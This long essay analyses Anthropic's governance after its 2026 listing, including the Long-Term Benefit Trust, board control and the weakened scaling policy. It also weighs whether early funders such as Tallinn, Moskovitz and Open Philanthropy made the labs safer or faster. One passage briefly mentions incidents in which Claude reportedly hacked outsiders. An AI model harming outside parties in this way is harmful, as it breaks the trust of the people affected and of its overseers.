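Anthropic later used non-voting shares with much larger investors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% after the 2026 listing, almost entirely in shares without votes on general matters. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also have contracts that determine when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner found no evidence that they had used these rights to put pressure on Anthropic, but it needs enormous amounts of computing power and so has good reason to keep them happy, which gives them leverage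 that Tallinn never had.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated mission and the interests of everyone the company affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as Anthropic's main addition to this form. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation normally still elect its directors, so the mission depends on whom they choose. The trust gives much of that choice to people with no financial interest in the company.

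According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company set up the arrangement at the end of its Series C in 2023 by creating Class T, a special class of stock that only the trust could own. The stock lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the number of directors they could elect grew as time passed and the company raised more money. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to choose four of the seven directors.

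The table combines Zinner's account of the final prospectus with *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post based on the company's charter shortly before the listing.

| Seats | Who chose them before the listing | Who chooses them now | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust | The trust, with an extra approval needed for one seat | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
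| 2 | Common shareholders | All voting shareholders; the founders' share has 50.1% of the votes | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| 1 | Investors with voting preferred shares | All voting shareholders; the founders' share has 50.1% of the votes | Yasmin Razavi |

Before the listing, outside investors as a group could choose one director. Tallinn and Moskovitz could presumably vote on that seat, but so could every later investor who held voting preferred shares. Outside investors lost this power with the listing, because the founders can now outvote everyone else on all three seats that the trust doesn't fill.

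An early investor who kept ordinary Class A shares now has no more control per share than someone who bought one on Nasdaq. A charity that is given shares doesn't necessarily control their votes either. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that two charitable shareholders had irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve renewable one-year terms. Four of the five places were filled at the time of the October filing:

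- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

None of the trustees is mainly known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees can take expert advice, and a former central banker has some experience of resisting outside pressure. But Tallinn chose Muehlhauser because he already understood the danger that worried Tallinn, and the trust doesn't guarantee that any of its directors will understand it.

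### What can the trust do now?

The trust has no vote on matters put to stockholders apart from choosing its directors, according to the registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the filing, the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise the company, but their main power is to replace directors who ignore them.

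Just before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could also block important decisions. But loops read the charter as requiring Anthropic only to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then try to stop the transfer through its directors, though it would need reliable directors and enough time to act.

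The trust didn't always have enough directors for a majority. Jay Kreps, who had held one of its seats, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, able to break most ties. For about five months before the listing, the trust's directors could therefore lose a vote if Razavi sided with the Amodeis. Vacancies had also mattered on OpenAI's board in 2023.

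A more serious limit, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, is that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic gives its employees a special class of stock with votes on a few protected matters. If he is right, the trust is weakest in a crisis like the one at OpenAI, because Anthropic's employees would have a formal way to help defeat it, without having to threaten to leave as OpenAI's staff did. This makes the trust a weaker check on a popular founder, though it could be defended as protection against a reckless or captured trust.

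The founders' power should eventually decline. Their special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This would make a hostile takeover harder. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust may matter most after the founders who designed it have left.

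The law may not constrain the board much. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of a board that receives a very high offer from a buyer it distrusts. An ordinary company may have to accept, while a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price. This gives well-meaning directors more freedom but doesn't require them to use it.

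There is little sign that the 2021 investors were responsible for the trust, which was the founders' project and came two years after the investment. Sympathetic shareholders may have made it easier to adopt, since other investors might have objected to losing control of the board. But Google had invested $300 million by early 2023, and both Google and Amazon later owned large stakes under the same arrangement, so evidently investors didn't have to be unusual to accept it.

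### Did investors make Anthropic more cautious?

The best early evidence of caution is the delay in releasing Claude. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released the chatbot much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. Claude came out in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT.

Tallinn and Moskovitz didn't need a quick return, and they may have helped by not pressing Anthropic to start selling its product. A venture capital fund might have done so, especially once OpenAI had shown how many people wanted such a product. This is probably the most plausible benefit of having them as shareholders. Still, Amodei had already said publicly in 2021 that he expected to concentrate on research, and the account of the delay comes from an investor. Amodei also says that Anthropic later delayed its Mythos model at substantial cost. Muehlhauser had left the board by then, so the founders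 were apparently willing to wait without him.

Anthropic's support for regulation also seems to have come from the founders. In 2023, the company supported government oversight in general terms. Amodei says it later played a key role in SB 53, a California law on safety at the largest AI developers, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But Tallinn wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models, which SB 53 does not do. If he lobbied Anthropic to support a cap, he doesn't seem to have succeeded.

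The company's record on regulation has also become less clear. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, leaked in 2026, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

We can't learn much about the investors' influence from these cautious acts, because the founders and investors probably wanted similar things. The 2023 pause letter is a better test. Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, and he wanted Anthropic to sign it. He had led Anthropic's first funding round, and the director he had argued for was still on the board. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, answered that it had a policy of not signing petitions.

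Tallinn complained of a "dissonance" between what people at the labs feared in private and what they were willing to do in public. He had apparently learned of their fears through his access, but he didn't get them to act. Signing the letter would not have stopped Anthropic from training anything, and a company can have ordinary reasons to avoid petitions. But an investor who couldn't persuade the company to sign was very unlikely to persuade it to pause.

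### The promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not show that it was keeping the risks of its models under control. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the commitments that applied regardless of what other labs did. Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

A reasonable argument for this is that if one lab stops and its rivals don't, the most powerful models may come from companies that care less about safety. But Anthropic's founders knew about this problem when they made the promise, and a promise to stop is useful mainly because it still applies when a lab has strong reasons to continue. The promise was also unenforceable, and Fowler had told funders to distrust promises of that kind in OpenAI's case.

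Neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz could have enforced the policy, which was Anthropic's own. By 2026 Tallinn no longer had his chosen director on the board, and Muehlhauser would have had only one vote in seven even if he had stayed. The trust had more power to resist the change, since it gained the right to choose a majority of the board that same month. The trustees are not known to have objected. They may have argued against the change in private, or they may have agreed with Amodei that promising to stop unilaterally had become unwise.

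The investors had their best chance to get a binding commitment in 2021, when Anthropic was small and its founders wanted shareholders like them. Tallinn could have asked for a contract that required outside approval before the company trained models above some level of danger, but there is no public sign that he did. Such a contract would have been hard to write, because nobody then knew how to measure that danger, and the founders might have gone to another investor. But without one, he was relying on the founders to keep agreeing with him.

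### Former allies turn against Anthropic

As the November 2026 listing approached, some prominent people in AI safety who had once sympathised with Anthropic publicly broke with it. Nolan reported that they now consider the company a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

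Anthropic's registration statement gives some support to the fear that the company will build AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. He also concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

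On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on letting AI systems build more powerful AI by themselves. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety.

Anthropic could be as dangerous as these critics think and still be the most careful of the frontier labs. Tallinn took roughly this position in 2023. He praised Anthropic's attention to safety, then said that it was dealing with dangerous technology and added, "I'm not sure if anyone should be."

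### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei had answered similar criticism at length in October 2026, a few weeks before the listing, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin had said that several things made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was, including its huge orders for computing power, its spending on automated AI research and the weaker scaling policy. He also objected to a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. The letter blamed a faulty set-up rather than the model's goals, and Anthropic later backed away from it.

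Amodei's reply, which Mowshowitz reprinted, centres on the idea of a "race to the top". If Anthropic shows that a company can build AI responsibly and still succeed, competitors will come under pressure to meet the same standard. He argued that this pressure is "hugely more effective" if the company setting the standard is "at the frontier". Other companies could ignore the example of a small, careful lab that they didn't need to compete with.

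He then listed decisions that he said had lost Anthropic money or political support, including adopting strong safeguards against biological weapons, supporting limits on chip exports and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He treated the spending on computing as ordinary business. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better, but defended its overall record.

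The costs he listed are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, but not that its rivals became safer as a result. The best evidence for that is probably Anthropic's scaling policy, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about eight months of its first version. But if a leading lab's promises can raise everyone's standards, weakening those promises can presumably lower them too. By Amodei's theory, the February 2026 change is therefore more serious than it would be at a company nobody copied.

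Amodei's theory also doesn't resolve Tallinn's original worry. The competition that pushes other labs to copy Anthropic's safeguards also pushes them to match its models, and both effects grow as Anthropic gets closer to the lead. Amodei has to believe that the effect on safeguards is larger. He may be right, but his list covers only what Anthropic did, and which effect is larger depends on what everyone else did in response.

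Staying at the frontier also made the early investors less important. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by the time it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz, so the whole Series A was less than a thousandth of its funding. Tallinn and Moskovitz had backed a small research company whose founders welcomed their presence and advice. Amodei's strategy required it to become one of the world's largest companies, with far richer investors and suppliers to consider.

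## What do Tallinn and Moskovitz now say about their investments?

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both think AI development is moving dangerously fast, including at Anthropic. Neither is known to have said he regrets investing in the company. The table sorts their main public statements about it into the four kinds of second thoughts: regretting the decision, disappointment with the lab, changing one's policy, and calling for AI development to stop.

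| Date | Who | What he said | Kind of second thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Tallinn | "Plan A failed"; Anthropic should have signed the pause letter | Disappointment, and a call for a pause |
| 2025 | Tallinn | Criticism of his investing is fair as a matter of policy, and he is open to changing the policy | Possible change of policy |
| April 2026 | Tallinn | Anthropic was right to hold back its Mythos model; his own voice there has shrunk | None; he mostly approved |
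| November 2026 | Moskovitz | He and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing"; all the leading labs should slow down | Disappointment, and a call to slow down |
| December 2026 | Tallinn | The process of AI helping to build more AI "needs to stop" | Call to stop |

### What did Tallinn think had failed?

Tallinn had owned Anthropic shares for almost two years when he told Semafor that Plan A had failed. He presumably meant his hope that worried investors could make the labs careful, because Semafor introduced the remark as his view of that strategy.

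He didn't think Anthropic was a bad company, and he admired its work on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. But he believed that the large labs, including Anthropic, were advancing so quickly that even conscientious companies could no longer keep AI under control. Because he thought backing a more careful company couldn't solve that problem, he turned to governments for a cap on computing power.

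Tallinn was disappointed over the pause letter, but three years later he told Manifold that the Future of Life Institute had debated it internally and settled on six months partly to make it obvious that no pause would be feasible unless governments stepped in. If the organisers already believed that, they can't have been very surprised when no lab paused. Tallinn was probably more disappointed that Anthropic wouldn't say in public what its people said to him, since signing would have done the company little harm.

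None of this amounts to regret. Tallinn also invested in Anthropic again in 2022, so he was evidently still content with his first investment a year after making it. But that was before ChatGPT and the commercial race that followed, and he could have changed his mind afterwards.

### The 2025 exchange

Tallinn came closest to discussing regret in 2025, when he joined a conversation on LessWrong about Anthropic's funders. He wrote that critics often ask why he invests in AI if he is so concerned about it. He called this "a fair criticism" when applied to a general policy followed by everyone in a similar position, rather than to a single investment. His own policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. He was open to improving it, but listed several facts about AI funding that any improvement would have to take into account.

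He was less apologetic about Anthropic. When he tried to imagine a world where he had declined to invest, he didn't see it "being obviously better", though he added that the difference might still become clear.

Tallinn's answer is cautious, and he claims less than he may seem to, since a world that isn't obviously better could still be somewhat better. He could equally have said that the world in which he invested isn't obviously better than the one in which he didn't. In effect, he was saying that he didn't know whether his investment had done more good than harm. Such uncertainty is arguably a good reason not to make a risky investment, particularly if the possible harm is human extinction. Once the investment has been made, the same uncertainty isn't a reason to regret it or to be proud of it.

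A commenter suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing in it, so that people thinking of working there would know what to watch for and could hold its executives to account. In his reply, Tallinn agreed that investing can look like endorsement and answered some of the commenter's other points, but he didn't take up this suggestion. It was a good one. His fear that Anthropic would add to the race became widely known only through the Semafor interview, nearly two years after he invested. If he had published it in 2021, along with what he expected Anthropic to do about it, outsiders could now check how well the company had met his expectations.

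Tallinn's openness to a new policy is therefore hard to classify. He accepted that his critics had a point, but he isn't known to have announced any change in what he will invest in.

### A more hopeful spring

In his latest Manifold interview, recorded in late April 2026, Tallinn was more pleased with Anthropic than he had been in 2023. The company had delayed releasing Mythos, then its most capable model. He called this the first serious counterexample to his belief that AI companies won't regulate themselves. He was also encouraged that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had both spoken at Davos in January in favor of some kind of slowdown. In 2023 he had complained that people who ran labs kept such thoughts private.

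The host asked whether Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, had helped to bring about the delay, the decision he most admired. "Not directly," he said. He explained that as Anthropic grew, each stakeholder had "less and less voice", and that the company now moved so fast that it was hard to follow from out of town (he lives in Estonia).

Tallinn also said he turned down a seat on Anthropic's board in 2021 because he thought it would be a conflict of interest and would get in the way of his work with groups like the Future of Life Institute. Later events support him, because as a director he could hardly have gone on the BBC to demand that Anthropic stop training its models. But by declining the seat, he gave up a vote on the board when Anthropic's founders most wanted investors like him.

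Tallinn's praise came about two months after Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down or stop regardless of what its rivals did. He told Manifold that a company that slows down alone just leaves the race, which continues without it. Anthropic's defenders make much the same argument for the weaker policy, so he would find it hard to condemn the company for adopting it.

His argument seems at first to count against delaying Mythos too, since Anthropic also did that alone. Tallinn hoped that one company's restraint might reduce the pressure on the others, but he didn't explain why this would work for Mythos and not for a general slowdown. Presumably a lab that holds back a finished model can keep training the next one, so it loses some revenue without falling behind its competitors, while a lab that stops training may fall behind permanently. If so, he was praising a fairly limited kind of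 caution.

Tallinn's words are a better guide than his tone to what he thinks of his own role. He said that if he gave up working on AI risk, we would probably be about 80% doomed. Yet he doesn't lose sleep over it and easily stays friendly with the heads of the labs, because he has never felt the danger intuitively. Some of his friends think he would be more effective if he trained himself to be more alarmed. Since he is so cheerful about a danger he considers enormous, he might be just as cheerful about a bad investment.

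He did express a general doubt about whether work in the field does good or harm. "Sign uncertainties are everywhere," he said, citing technical safety research that ended up helping companies build more capable AI. By his account, even people who do only safety work can't be sure they are helping, which makes his uncertainty about Anthropic less unusual. But the two activities may not be equally risky, because a safety researcher may speed up AI by accident, while an investor in a frontier lab knows that much of the money will go towards training more powerful models.

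### "That process needs to stop"

In December 2026, Tallinn told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people failed to keep control of AI. Dina's report of the interview said he wanted to stop AI from helping to build more AI, a process he thinks is making AI's abilities grow exponentially. He proposed a moratorium during which people could keep using existing models.

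He had been moving towards this position for years. In 2023 he wanted a six-month pause and a cap on computing power. In April 2026 he told Manifold that a good future would probably involve slowing down a lot and adopting the tools that already exist. By December he was calling for both more urgently, with no six-month limit on the slowdown.

Someone might give up on a cap and ask for a halt because caps have practical problems. An Anthropic co-founder said the same week that most of the Claude models of 2026 had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, so a cap at that level would not have stopped most of them. Another option is to limit pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further in skills such as coding. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed industry-wide limits based partly on a measure of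 this kind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that labs could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He also thought that a cap on loss alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which may be riskier.

A complete halt to training would avoid these problems, because nobody would have to choose a limit. But it would demand far more from every lab, and governments would still have to find out whether anyone was training in secret. Tallinn isn't known to have said that problems with caps changed his mind, and he may just have become more frightened.

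He called it a step in the right direction that the Trump administration had recently stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. In April he had praised Anthropic for holding a model back voluntarily. The BBC interview fits the change of strategy he described to Manifold. Talking to legislators hadn't got far with the current US administration, so he was trying to create popular demand for rules.

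His approval of the government's decision is also good evidence that he means what he says. Many shareholders in AI companies support rules in general terms, but far fewer welcome a government blocking a product of the company that supplies most of their fortune.

But in the interview as reported, Tallinn doesn't say what he now thinks of his 2021 decision to help start Anthropic. He complained mainly about governments, none of which, he said, had realised what was about to happen. Even if they had all stopped training that week, as he wanted, it would still be unclear whether he should have helped start the company.

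### What did Moskovitz say?

Moskovitz gave his fullest known verdict on the investment to the New York Times on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he said, in the passage quoted by Jacobine. He added that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down. The newspaper took this as his attempt to distance himself somewhat from the company. He had also said in several social media posts that he worried Anthropic, and AI in general, was advancing too quickly for society to control.

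He explained why the couple invested but didn't say whether they were right to. He did express mild disappointment. He would have had little reason to say that he hadn't invested to promote racing unless he thought Anthropic was now racing, and he went on to assume that it was. He was careful to include its competitors, so he wasn't accusing Anthropic of being worse than they are.

The investment has at least partly failed by Moskovitz's own standard. He wanted safety without a race, and he now sees a race that includes Anthropic. He could still believe that Anthropic has done more for safety than whatever company would have taken its place. He could also argue that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere, which was part of his defense of the OpenAI grant. But he isn't known to have made that argument about Anthropic, and it wouldn't show that his money had promoted safety.

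There is some reason to believe Moskovitz's account of his motives, though people tend to remember their motives as better than they were, especially when an investment has made billions and reporters are asking about it. He had funded AI safety work for years, and long before the listing he and Tuna gave up any personal profit from selling the shares. He had also worried before that day that AI was moving too fast.

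Moskovitz addressed his demands to the companies, while Tallinn addressed his to governments because he doesn't think a company can usefully slow down alone. Moskovitz partly allowed for this problem by asking all the labs to slow down together, but he didn't say who should go first or what should happen to a lab that refused. Anthropic, which seems willing to slow down only if the whole industry does, could therefore agree with almost everything Moskovitz said and carry on as before.

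The current opinions of the other Series A investors are harder to judge, because they have attracted much less attention. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, like Tallinn, invested again in 2022, which suggests that it was satisfied after the first year. But Anthropic was tiny then and is now one of the largest companies in the world, so that investment is weak evidence of the center's view today. FTX later sold its shares as part of its bankruptcy, so the sale isn't evidence of anyone's view of AI.

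### How much does Tallinn have at stake?

In September 2026 the Estonian business daily Äripäev ranked Tallinn as the country's richest person, with more than €10 billion. Its journalists said that most of this came from Anthropic. By the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the estimate had risen to €15.5 billion, according to *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Russian-language Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости.

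The size of Tallinn's stake isn't public, but these outside estimates of his total wealth suggest an upper limit. In September, Äripäev cited a recent valuation of Anthropic at nearly $2 trillion. If the company was worth that much at the listing, a stake that accounted for Tallinn's entire fortune would be about 1% of Anthropic, roughly the share his fund once held in DeepMind.

Journalists have described this fortune in very different ways. Forbes.kz described Anthropic as one of the projects Tallinn had funded over the years to make AI safer. Its headline was that Anthropic had made him a billionaire, although Semafor had already called him one in 2023. The Wall Street Journal ran a less flattering profile in September, which portrayed him as a man making billions from a technology he fears, according to Деловые ведомости's *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026).

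### Is it consistent to call for a halt and keep the shares?

Tallinn can make a good case that keeping his shares is consistent with wanting a moratorium. When an investor sells listed shares, the money comes from the buyer, and the company goes on training its models. The new owner would probably care less about safety than he does. Selling about 1% of a company this large is also unlikely to lower its share price for long. A government moratorium, by contrast, would stop every lab at once. The owner of a fishing boat can sincerely want a quota for the whole fleet and keep fishing until there is one, because tying up a single boat won't save the fish. Tallinn's position is easier to defend than the boat owner's, since merely holding shares doesn't add to the harm he wants to prevent.

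A halt would also probably cost him a lot of money, which makes his call for one more believable. Anyone who values Anthropic at nearly $2 trillion is presumably counting on better models, so its shares would very likely fall if a government banned it from training them. Under his proposal, Anthropic could still sell access to its existing models and would save much of what it now spends on training, which might offset some of the loss. A freeze could also protect the biggest developers' lead, and the BBC noted that some people dismiss the industry's calls for rules as an attempt to do that.

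One argument against Tallinn is that he campaigns for one outcome while owning shares that would do best under another. The shares will be worth most if governments ignore his warnings, the labs keep training, and the result isn't fatal. People often hedge against losing an argument, and doing so isn't dishonest. However, no investment can protect anyone from extinction within a few years, which Tallinn says is the likely alternative to human control.

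Tallinn's shares may also help Anthropic recruit. He told Manifold that lab leaders who admit AI could be catastrophic find it easier to hire talented people, because such people don't respect a leader who dismisses the danger. A famous investor who shares those fears could similarly reassure people considering a job at Anthropic, as long as he remains an owner.

Tallinn's shares may also make it harder for him to persuade governments. A minister who hears him say that training AI may kill everyone could reasonably ask why he still owns part of a company that trains it. Tallinn has a ready answer, but it takes several steps to explain, while a protest sale would need no explanation. On the other hand, reporters listen to him partly because of the shares. Dina's headline called him an Anthropic investor, and a call for a halt is more newsworthy from someone with billions at stake than from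 a campaigner. But he would keep most of this advantage if he sold, since he would still have led Anthropic's first funding round.

I think keeping the shares is consistent with calling for a halt. The best reason to sell is that it would send a clearer message, but Tallinn can reasonably doubt that one day of headlines would be worth giving up the stake. It is also too early to infer much from his keeping it, because Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than three weeks when he spoke to the BBC, and early investors often have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell.

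Moskovitz has less of a conflict to explain than Tallinn. He wants the labs to slow down, and Anthropic could do that and still be a valuable company. He has also arranged not to profit personally from a sale.

Buying new shares from a frontier lab would be much harder to reconcile with Tallinn's position, because the money would help the company pay for the training he wants to stop, as his money did in 2021 and 2022. He could still argue that another investor would have provided the money anyway, but he would be taking part in something he now says could end in extinction within a few years. Whether he would back another such lab is therefore a better test of his views than whether he sells his old shares. In 2025 he said he was open to a different policy, and he isn't known to have ruled out another such investment since.

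## Would the labs have grown as fast without these funders?

Moskovitz says OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and Tallinn says the same of Anthropic. If they are right, the labs would have grown just as fast with other funders' money.

### Could OpenAI have found other donors?

Moskovitz put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He was almost certainly right, since OpenAI was more than a year old when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. Another user of the Effective Altruism Forum told him that most critics worried instead that the grant had sped up OpenAI's progress, by giving it more money or better terms from investors than it would otherwise have had.

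Moskovitz thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit arm and sought investors before 2019. Another possibility was that the original donors, who had in theory promised up to $1 billion, would have given more.

According to OpenAI (2024), Musk said OpenAI should announce a $1 billion commitment, but the non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore almost a third of what donors other than Musk gave.

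Musk also stopped giving in 2017. Altman testified that Musk cut off donations of $5 million a quarter after not getting his way, The Mendocino Voice reported. This left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash", meaning its money would soon run out. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) adds that OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under $50 million. The major donors included Good Ventures, Reid Hoffman's foundation, Amazon's cloud business and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Altman was defending the decision to create a for-profit arm, so he had reason to emphasise the non-profit's lack of money, but its tax filings support his account.

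### How many months did the grant buy?

The table uses the filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* and assumes that Open Philanthropy paid $10 million in each of the three years. The last column divides the $10 million by OpenAI's average monthly spending.

| Year | OpenAI's spending | Donations received | Grant as a share of donations | Runway from $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $28.7 million | $33.2 million | 30% | 4.2 months |
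| 2018 | $51.5 million | $49.9 million | 20% | 2.3 months |
| 2019 | $3.3 million (non-profit only) | $33.6 million | 30% | At most about 2.3 months |

The filing's 2019 spending figure is misleading because it leaves out OpenAI's for-profit arm, where most of the work had moved. The table therefore uses the 2018 spending rate for 2019. By this estimate, the whole grant was worth up to 8.8 months of runway, though the true figure is probably lower because OpenAI was growing.

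OpenAI had little in reserve. At the end of 2017 it owned $7.1 million more than it owed, so without that year's $10 million it would have owed $2.9 million more than it owned. A year later the surplus was $2.2 million, or about two weeks' spending.

Even the $49.9 million for 2018 overstates how well the fundraising went that year, because a donor had promised $20 million of it in 2017, according to *Schedule O*, a note attached to the OpenAI non-profit's 2018 filing. The note doesn't name the donor. It may have been Open Philanthropy, which would have had exactly $20 million left to pay after a first instalment of $10 million, but the match may be a coincidence. If Open Philanthropy did pay the rest in 2018, the total is still about 8.8 months, with none of it falling in 2019.

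These months are the effect if nobody had replaced the money. If someone else might have given the same amount at the same time, the expected effect is:

8.8 months × (1 − the chance of replacement)

If there was a 50% chance that other money would have replaced the grant, the grant's effect falls to 4.4 months. At 80% the effect is a little under two months, and at 90% it is less than four weeks. Moskovitz's view that the grant added nothing requires a chance close to 100%.

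Musk's departure from OpenAI comes closest to testing this. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he was OpenAI's biggest financial backer during the 2017 negotiations. OpenAI still increased its spending by 80% the year after it lost him, which suggests that even a very large donor was replaceable. But Open Philanthropy's money was part of what replaced his. And a lab that raises only half of what it wants has presumably already asked most of the likely donors, so it can't count on them for another $10 million when one donor says no.

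The chance that other donors would have replaced the whole grant was therefore probably well below 90%. Moskovitz's argument is stronger if the replacement money would have come from investors, as he mostly assumed.

Even then, an extra month of runway for OpenAI wouldn't have brought powerful AI a month closer, because OpenAI could have hired more slowly for a while without it, and other labs would have carried on. The money was also tiny compared with what OpenAI expected to need. OpenAI later recounted that by early 2017 its leaders thought AGI would take billions of dollars in computing power. In July 2017, Sutskever hoped the hardware would cost less than $10 billion. A grant of $10 million a year could only have helped OpenAI survive until someone else paid for that computing power.

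### Balls from an urn

A forum user argued that a few months of survival might have mattered a great deal, because nobody can predict which experiments will work and a lab with more money can try more of them before it has to persuade the next investor. The user compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, meaning an extremely impressive model.

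The chance of at least one win in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. OpenAI's other donors gave it about $100 million from 2016 to 2019, enough for 100 draws and a 63% chance of winning. Another $30 million raises this to 73%. But if OpenAI had access to $1 billion, it would have been almost certain to win without the grant, which would have added practically nothing. The user accepted that the effect must be small for a lab with access to much more money. The donations OpenAI received suggest that it was closer to the $100 million case, at least until it found investors.

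Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He had watched many funding rounds as a director of Vicarious, which was purely a research lab for most of its life. Raising money there took only someone who was excited about the story and some smaller achievements along the way. He thought OpenAI needed only a model good enough to raise $30 million, at any valuation, rather than one that would persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion.

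He is probably right that research doesn't simply succeed or fail. OpenAI was already making progress in 2017 on an AI that played the video game Dota, and results like that keep investors interested. The 1% is also invented, so the ten-point gain is only an illustration. But the user's basic point still holds, because a lab with only two weeks' money has to drop some experiments that a richer lab would repeat.

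### What if investors had come sooner?

If Moskovitz is right that OpenAI would otherwise have turned to investors earlier, the grant delayed that move. Investors could have supplied far more than the grant's $10 million a year, so OpenAI might have grown faster without Open Philanthropy. This may be why he hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed OpenAI down.

An earlier deal might also have been worse for safety. In 2019 Microsoft accepted a deal that gave it no vote on the non-profit's board. A poorer lab with less to show might have had to offer an investor more control or promise a product sooner, in which case the grant may have delayed powerful AI. The lab might equally have found no investor and shrunk, in which case the grant may have brought powerful AI forward. There is little evidence about which was more likely.

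Open Philanthropy's grant may also have made it easier for OpenAI's other founders to refuse Musk, a possibility Moskovitz didn't raise. Musk wanted control of a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, and his donations were his main means of pressure. Open Philanthropy gave $10 million that year, half of what he had been giving annually. If the money did help the founders refuse him, it mattered more for who ran OpenAI than for how fast it grew.

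### Would venture capitalists have funded Anthropic?

Tallinn is even more confident than Moskovitz. In the 2025 exchange on LessWrong, he wrote that well-known AI founders "have no trouble raising funds". He thought that in most worlds where he declined to invest, venture capital firms would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people who had left OpenAI. The founders might even have got a better valuation, and so given up a smaller share of the company for the same money.

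But people who were raising money for Anthropic in 2021 remember investors being reluctant. Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) reported that venture capitalists "weren't sold on Anthropic", which had no product or revenue and wanted hundreds of millions of dollars. Daniela Amodei told the magazine that investors didn't see AI as an exciting investment. In 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), Midha, an early investor, says that 21 of 22 venture firms turned Anthropic down.

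*The Early Days of Anthropic*, Podcast Digest's summary of Midha's interview, adds that he made the introductions himself, that most of the firms asked "what's GPT-3?", and that Anthropic cut its target from $500 million to $100 million. Several of Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3, a language model, at OpenAI. The summary's details may not be reliable, because it also credits Bankman-Fried and Amazon with helping to close this first round, although both invested later.

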